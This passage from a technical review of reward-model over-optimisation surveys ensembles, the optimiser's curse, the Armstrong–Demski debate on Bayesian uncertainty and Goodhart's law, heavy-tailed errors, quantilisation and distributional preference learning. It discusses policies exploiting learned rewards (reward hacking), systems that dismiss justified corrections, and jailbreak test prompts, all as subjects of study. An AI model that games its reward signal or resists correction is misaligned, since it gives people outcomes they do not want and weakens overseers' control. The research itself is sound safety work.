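These comparisons show that training improved the model, but they do not test for over-optimisation, because a policy can exploit its reward model and still beat the untrained model. Duan and colleagues' best-of-n experiment is more relevant. As n grew, the gold reward of the ordinary proxy's choices began to fall, while BNRM's choices continued to agree with the gold model.

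### What the different judges can detect

| Study | Policy size | Source of uncertainty | Rule | Optimiser | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 5 fine-tuning seeds | minimum or variance penalty | best-of-n | 7-billion gold model | no decline up to n = 12,500 |
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 5 fine-tuning seeds | minimum or variance penalty | PPO | 7-billion gold model | no decline with a small KL penalty |
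| Eisenstein and colleagues | 770 million for summaries | 5 pretraining or fine-tuning seeds | mean, median and others | best-of-n and PPO | larger reward model, PaLM 2 | better than one model, but shared errors remain |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Laplace-LoRA | variance or standard-deviation penalty | best-of-n | 7-billion gold model | less decline |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 3 heads on one model | minimum | PPO | 6.7-billion gold model | similar to 3 full models |
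| Yu and colleagues | 3 billion | error in predicting features | penalty on the error | best-of-n | correct answers | 81.1% against 71.5% on GSM8K at n = 512 |
| Duan and colleagues | 8 billion | distributions over factors and weights | sparse priors | PPO | benchmarks, GPT-4.1, two people | better than untrained, uneven across benchmarks |

The most favourable results for ensembles come from gold-model tests, which leave out some of the hardest errors. A gold model applies one standard to every response, and randomly added wrong labels favour no particular kind of answer, but people's mistakes are often systematic. If annotators tend to trust a confident tone, every member of an ensemble will learn to reward it, and more data of the same kind will strengthen the error. Gold-model tests can therefore show that caution works against limited data and random noise, but they provide little evidence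 about whether it works against systematic human errors.

The choice of judge can also hide a failure. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the judge that shared the proxies' training data missed some over-optimisation that PaLM 2 detected. General language models are biased judges too, so they can miss other problems. Counting lists or measuring length doesn't depend on a judge, but it finds only the habits researchers thought to look for. Checking whether answers are correct is the most reliable measure in the table, but it works only for questions that have a correct answer.

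Human judgements of the final responses would be the most direct evidence of what people prefer. Duan and colleagues collected such judgements for only 50 pairs and did not include a policy trained on an ordinary reward model for comparison. A more informative study would train one policy with a cautious rule and one without, continue until the one without over-optimises, and have people compare their responses at several stages of training.

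### Cost and use in practice

A larger reward model and a stronger KL penalty are simpler alternatives to an ensemble. Coste and colleagues argue that fine-tuning several copies of an existing model takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger one. This argument is weaker now that developers can choose among open pretrained models of many sizes. In their main experiment, Coste and colleagues used five proxies with 220 million parameters in total, but did not test an individual proxy of that size. Their results show that an ensemble improves on one of its members, but not whether it beats a single model that uses the same total compute.

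Ensembles still helped at 1.3 billion parameters, so they can also be combined with larger models. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models so that others could study ensembles with different pretraining without having to pretrain the models themselves. Ahmed and colleagues' heads used less memory during PPO than their full ensemble and needed one pass over the training data instead of three. Caution adds about as much computation as scoring the responses a second time, and BNRM adds only a small network to an ordinary reward model.

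A stronger KL penalty needs no extra computation, but it reduces the reward the policy achieves. In Coste and colleagues' noisy experiment, the ensemble allowed a penalty 20 times smaller than a single proxy needed. The two methods complement each other. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably start with the KL penalty and add a shared-network ensemble if the penalty has to be so strong that the policy hardly improves.

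The benefit also depends on how hard the developer optimises. Ensembles had their clearest success in best-of-n with thousands of responses per prompt, which takes too much computation for ordinary use. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours of GPU time to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO and two other training methods fell well short. But at the largest divergences, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt, which they consider impractical for deployment. The reinforcement learning experiments are therefore more relevant to most developers, but their results are more mixed.

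There is much less evidence about deployed models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe ensembling as a widely used practice, but the works they cite are research experiments. The policies in the table have at most 8 billion parameters, and Coste and colleagues called for tests on larger models. Coste and colleagues also collected all their comparisons in advance, and left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep retraining the reward model on new responses.

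## When the true reward function is not among the candidates

Most of the guarantees in the earlier sections assume realizability, meaning that the true reward function is one of the candidates. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability by a likelihood, so a function that starts with probability zero stays at zero, whatever the person does. Suppose the person in the running example really has a fourth reward function, R4, under which A is worth −20. The worst-case rule's guarantee that A would earn at least 4 is then false.

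| Earlier result | What can happen if the true function is missing |
|---|---|
| Averaging gives the highest expected reward | The expectation covers only wrong functions |
| A free answer never lowers expected reward | An answer can move the system from a good response to a bad one |
| Thompson sampling has low regret | The system can settle on a bad response and lose reward in every round |
| The max-min policy earns at least its worst-case score | The true reward can be lower than that score |
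| Uncertainty gives a system a reason to accept correction | The system can mistake a justified correction for a slip |

Even when realizability holds, a system can still overestimate what it will achieve if its prior is wrong.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85. With 30 options it averages about 2.0, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

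The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. In their correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report an average disappointment of 0.54 when the three true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. They had originally reported 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

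Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. If true rewards follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance τ², and the errors have variance s², the posterior mean is

τ² / (τ² + s²) · estimate.

With 100 responses and τ² = s² = 1, the highest estimate averages 3.55, but the true reward of that response averages only 1.77. The formula halves every estimate, so it also gives 1.77.

This works for any correct prior, however many options the system searches. *AISC team report*, from a 2023 AI Safety Camp project, explains why. Given the data, the expected true reward of each response equals its posterior mean. This also holds for the response the system picks, because its choice depends only on the data.

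The bias returns if the prior is wrong. If the system assumes τ = 2 in the example, it multiplies its estimates by 0.8 instead of 0.5 and expects 2.84, which is 1.06 too high. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that Smith and Winkler's hierarchical model reduces this risk by learning the prior from the estimates, but the system must then know the error variance. In the example, the estimates have a variance of about 2, so subtracting the error variance of 1 gives a τ² of about 1.

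Shrinking all estimates by the same factor corrects the forecast without changing the choice. The choice changes only when some estimates are less reliable than others. An estimate of 4 with an error variance of 9 shrinks to 0.4, while an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5.

### Does Bayesian uncertainty defeat Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure under optimisation. The optimiser's curse is its mildest form, regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to unfamiliar situations where the measure no longer tracks the goal. If a correct prior removes the regressional form, a good enough distribution over reward functions might remove every form.

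Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that it largely can. His 2019 essay *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a robot that can stay on a left or a right square. One candidate reward function, with a probability of 50.1%, rewards turns on the left, and the other, with 49.9%, rewards turns on the right. A robot that maximises average reward stays on the left for ever. Armstrong argues that even someone who cared only about the right square would have accepted this rule in advance, without knowing which function would be more probable. Moving back and forth between the squares would only waste turns.

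According to Armstrong, people fear such outcomes because they know things about their values that the robot's candidates leave out. The essay concludes that averaging is reasonably safe under three conditions:

- The true function is among the candidates, and the prior does not give it an unfairly low probability.
- The candidates are on a common scale.
- If the person's values have diminishing returns, the candidates include this.

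Armstrong considers the first condition the hardest to ensure, since a prior that favours simple functions tends to favour crude proxies over complicated human values. A later essay, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, adds that no mixture of candidates can make up for a variable missing from all of them. For example, if every candidate depends only on economic output and human survival, the system will never give any weight to happiness.

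In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, AI safety researcher Abram Demski replied to an earlier version of Armstrong's case. A weighted average of imperfect reward functions is itself imperfect, so Demski asks why it should withstand strong optimisation when its components cannot. The average may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation, but that is a difference of degree. Uncertainty also encourages hedging only weakly, because averaging accepts a terrible result under one candidate in return for moderate gains under the others, as with response B.

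Demski also argues that regressional Goodhart calls for calibration, which Bayes' rule does not guarantee. Suppose options with a predicted value above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would lower such predictions, but a Bayesian system might never do so if none of its candidates can express the pattern. Even a calibrated learner can correct only the kinds of predictions it has often checked, and extreme options are rare by definition.

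Armstrong agreed that realizability is necessary and proposed to guarantee it by definition. A fixed procedure would turn observations of a person into their reward function, so the correct function would be whatever the procedure produced. Demski tentatively answered that methods that don't require realizability would be more robust, partly because people do not have exact reward functions. Armstrong's proposal also shifts the problem to the procedure, which can be wrong about people just as a list of candidates can.

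### How much probability does the true function need?

Demski's most specific claim is that the true function needs a probability above one half to be guaranteed any consideration. Suppose every candidate is scaled so that its worst option is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, and the true function has probability 0.49. One option may be worth 1 under the true function and 0 under all the others, while a second option has these values reversed. Their averages are 0.49 and 0.51, so the system picks the second option, which is the worst one for the person.

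Above one half, this cannot happen. The truly best option has an average of at least w. If the system picks an option whose true value is v, that option's average is at most w·v + (1 − w), so

w·v + (1 − w) ≥ w, and therefore v ≥ 2 − 1/w.

The person is guaranteed 4% of the best possible value when w = 0.51, 50% when w = 2/3, and 89% when w = 0.9. Demski's threshold is therefore correct as a worst case, but only if the candidates are on a common scale. Otherwise, a candidate with a wide enough range of rewards can outweigh one with a high probability.

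The typical case can be much better. A compromise worth 0.6 under every candidate would beat both options in the example. Averaging can also select the true function's best option when that function has a probability of 20% and eight other candidates have 10% each, if each of the eight has a different best option. It fails to do so when the eight share a best option that is the worst under the true function.

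Armstrong replied that Demski's claim holds only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. Suppose the system divides a budget between two goals whose reward functions have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. If both rewards are linear, the second goal gets the whole budget. If both grow like the square root of the resources, the first goal gets 31% of the budget and reaches 55% of its maximum. Diminishing returns therefore ensure that the first goal gets something, but its share can be small. With a probability of 0.1, it would get about 1% of the budget and reach 11% of its maximum. The argument also does not apply to choices that cannot be divided, such as which single response to give.

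Demski agreed that a further assumption was needed but was reluctant to make one about resources. A more promising assumption might be that all the probable candidates fit the same data and therefore agree about a lot. But they agree most about familiar options, and a powerful optimiser searches for unfamiliar ones that most of the candidates rate extremely highly. One commenter objected that a system would ask the person about any option its candidates disagreed about. Demski answered that questions have diminishing returns, and that the system may be left with candidates that no available evidence can distinguish.

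Demski mentions a weighted product as an alternative to averaging. It raises the value each candidate gives a response to the power of that candidate's probability, then multiplies the results. In the running example, A, B and D are each the worst response under one of the three candidates, so each gets a value of 0 there on the scale from 0 to 1, and its product is zero. C has the highest product, 0.46. But this result depends entirely on where zero is set on each candidate's scale.

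In a later essay, Armstrong criticises worst-case rules because taking the minimum ignores how much the system gives up to avoid a small loss, and argues that any good reason for taking the minimum is also information that could improve the mixture. However, the minimum has an advantage when the true function is missing. The commenter who expected the system to ask about disagreements also pointed out that it is enough for each plan the person would veto to be ruled out by at least one candidate. The max-min guarantee then needs only one candidate that rates the chosen policy no higher than the true function does. Under averaging, higher ratings from the other candidates can outweigh that candidate's rating.

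Armstrong's conclusion follows from the stated conditions, but Demski is right that Bayesian reasoning does not ensure that these conditions hold. A designer who cannot check whether they hold has good reason to limit how hard the system optimises.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty is the usual way to limit how far a policy moves from its starting model as it optimises a learned reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely when the learned reward equals the true reward plus a heavy-tailed error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential in x, and light-tailed otherwise.

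Suppose that, under the reference policy, a response gets a learned reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises this probability to c/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average learned reward rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of its responses score more than t. The KL divergence is about

(c/t) · log(c·t²).

With c = 10 and t = 10,000, this is 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it is 0.0003 nats, although the learned reward still rises by at least 10. A policy can therefore gain an arbitrarily large learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. The true reward hardly changes if it is light-tailed, because nearly all the responses are the same as before. If the probability that the learned reward exceeds t were e^(−t) instead, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats, however large t was.

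The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty would more likely produce both a large learned reward and a large divergence. They consider failure likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. Limiting the learned reward to a fixed range rules out the problem but can distort goals that really are heavy-tailed, such as a trader's profits.

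They also proved that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the intuition for the bell curve. Fewer than 1% of values more than four standard deviations above the mean are also more than five above it, so a very high sum of true reward and error most likely combines fairly high values of both.

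Independence between the error and the true reward is essential here. Kwa and colleagues consider a true reward that follows a standard normal distribution, with an error of standard deviation 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and no error otherwise. The learned reward is unbiased and light-tailed, but the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. They state that the true reward approaches 0 under strong selection. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, the top of the range where errors occur, but either way the true reward stops growing.

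Real reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored thousands of texts with two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the rewards mostly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02 and increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats. They conclude that the over-optimisation seen by Gao and colleagues probably comes from errors that depend on the true reward, although a stronger search might still find heavy tails.

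A posterior can help with heavy-tailed errors if its error model includes them. Suppose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 1 in 99% of cases and 100 in the remaining 1%. The table compares the correct posterior mean with the one computed by a system that assumes the standard deviation is always 1.

| Learned reward | Correct posterior mean | Posterior mean without rare large errors |
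|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Under the correct posterior, a score of 8 is almost certainly an error, so the system prefers a response that scores 5. *AISC team report* found the same pattern in simulations where the size of the error varied at random between options. But the two posteriors are nearly the same up to a score of 5, a range that covers almost all the data a system would ever receive. Ordinary data therefore provide little evidence about which one is right, and a Laplace approximation assumes a bell curve from the start. If the posterior mean is wrong and heavy-tailed, the theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies to it as to any other learned reward.

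### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Quantilisation limits optimisation without relying on a model of the errors. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution that people trust, such as the behaviour of the reference policy. It ranks the possible actions by learned reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. Jessica Taylor developed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and presented it at a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the method, illustrates the problem of unlimited optimisation with a system that maximises its stock market winnings even if this causes a crash.

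Write γ(y) for the base probability of action y. The quantiliser's probability of choosing y is at most γ(y)/q. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under the base distribution.

The proof uses no candidate reward functions, so it does not assume realizability. The cost can be anything the designers forgot, even if they never identify it.

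Suppose one base action in a million is a disaster that loses 1,000 points. With q = 1%, the probability of disaster is at most one in 10,000, so the expected loss is at most 0.1 points. A maximiser might choose a disastrous action every time. If the learned rewards follow a bell curve, the top 1% of actions score on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.1% score 3.4. Reducing q from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises the average score by 0.7 standard deviations but multiplies the bound on the risk by ten.

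Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It can only return one of its n draws, so it raises any response's probability at most n-fold. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound on expected harm as a quantiliser with q = 1%. The exponential weighting from a KL penalty has no such fixed limit. In the heavy-tailed example with t = 10,000, the new policy made the extreme responses a billion times more likely.

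A quantiliser can still be useless. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward model's errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails, choosing at random among responses that score above a very high threshold earns no more true reward than the average response. In that case, making q very small removes the benefit while the bound on harm keeps rising.

The guarantee also weakens over many steps. If a system quantilises each of ten successive actions separately with q = 50%, the harm could be up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as great as under the base distribution. Quantilising over whole plans avoids this, but good plans may be extremely rare in the base distribution.

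When some observed rewards are corrupt, random choice has a further advantage. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.8, but 5 of them are really worth 0. An agent that picks one of the 100 at random and stays there earns at least 0.76 on average, while an agent that maximises observed reward may choose one of the 5 corrupt states. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a bound based on this idea, and notes that the agent that picks at random may give up a lot of observed reward.

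Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), ask where the trusted distribution should come from and how designers should choose the acceptable risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. They add that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its own caution when it improves itself or builds other agents. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests setting q from a bound on the reliability of the learned reward. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* includes how to get such a bound, and how best to use it, among its open questions.

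### Several people modelled as one

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward function. If those people want different things, there may be no true reward function for the candidates to include.

Suppose half of the people in the running example have reward function R1 and half have R3. R1 people almost always prefer B to A, and R3 people almost always prefer A to B, so the pooled answers split evenly. The system assumes that all the answers come from one person with α = 1. Under R1 or R3, half of the answers would be serious mistakes. R2 fits better because it puts only 4 points between A and B, which makes mistakes more likely. After four answers, two each way, the probability of R2 is 97%. After ten, it is 99.99%. The system is then almost certain of a reward function that nobody has, and gives D, which is worth 0 to half of the people and 3 to the others.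 Either A or C would have been worth 4 on average.

Ensembles and the Laplace approximation cannot detect this problem because they measure only epistemic uncertainty. With 10,000 evenly split comparisons between two responses, the Laplace approximation would give a reward difference of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.02, even if every person had a strong preference.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is, their mood or the instructions they received. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to another option, averaged over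 all the others. In the example with R1 and R3 people, A has the highest Borda count, so comparing all the pairs without restricting the candidate reward functions would have led to a good choice.

The Borda count gives little weight to how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 20 to the other 20%. Its average value is 3.2, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Because the Borda count is a voting rule,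 people can also sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of rewards that represents disagreement between people or objectives. One version predicts a mean and a variance, like the variance heads described earlier, and the other predicts probabilities for a fixed list of reward levels. They tested both on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. With the mean-and-variance version, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. They explained only 53% for the two combined, which means the method had detected the conflict between the objectives.

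The next test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one. The cautious versions score each response by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
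| Ordinary | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward levels | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Reward levels, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution helped both versions and reduced accuracy by at most two points. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on these scores, so the table shows which responses the reward models score higher, not how a trained system would behave.

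Caution about disagreement can also go wrong. In the Pell Grant example, the worst result of including the information is −1 and the worst result of leaving it out is 0, so a cautious system leaves it out. If low-income students' rewards are instead set at −20 for leaving it out and 0 for including it, the cautious system includes it. The two versions differ only by a constant added to the low-income students' reward function, and comparisons cannot determine that constant.
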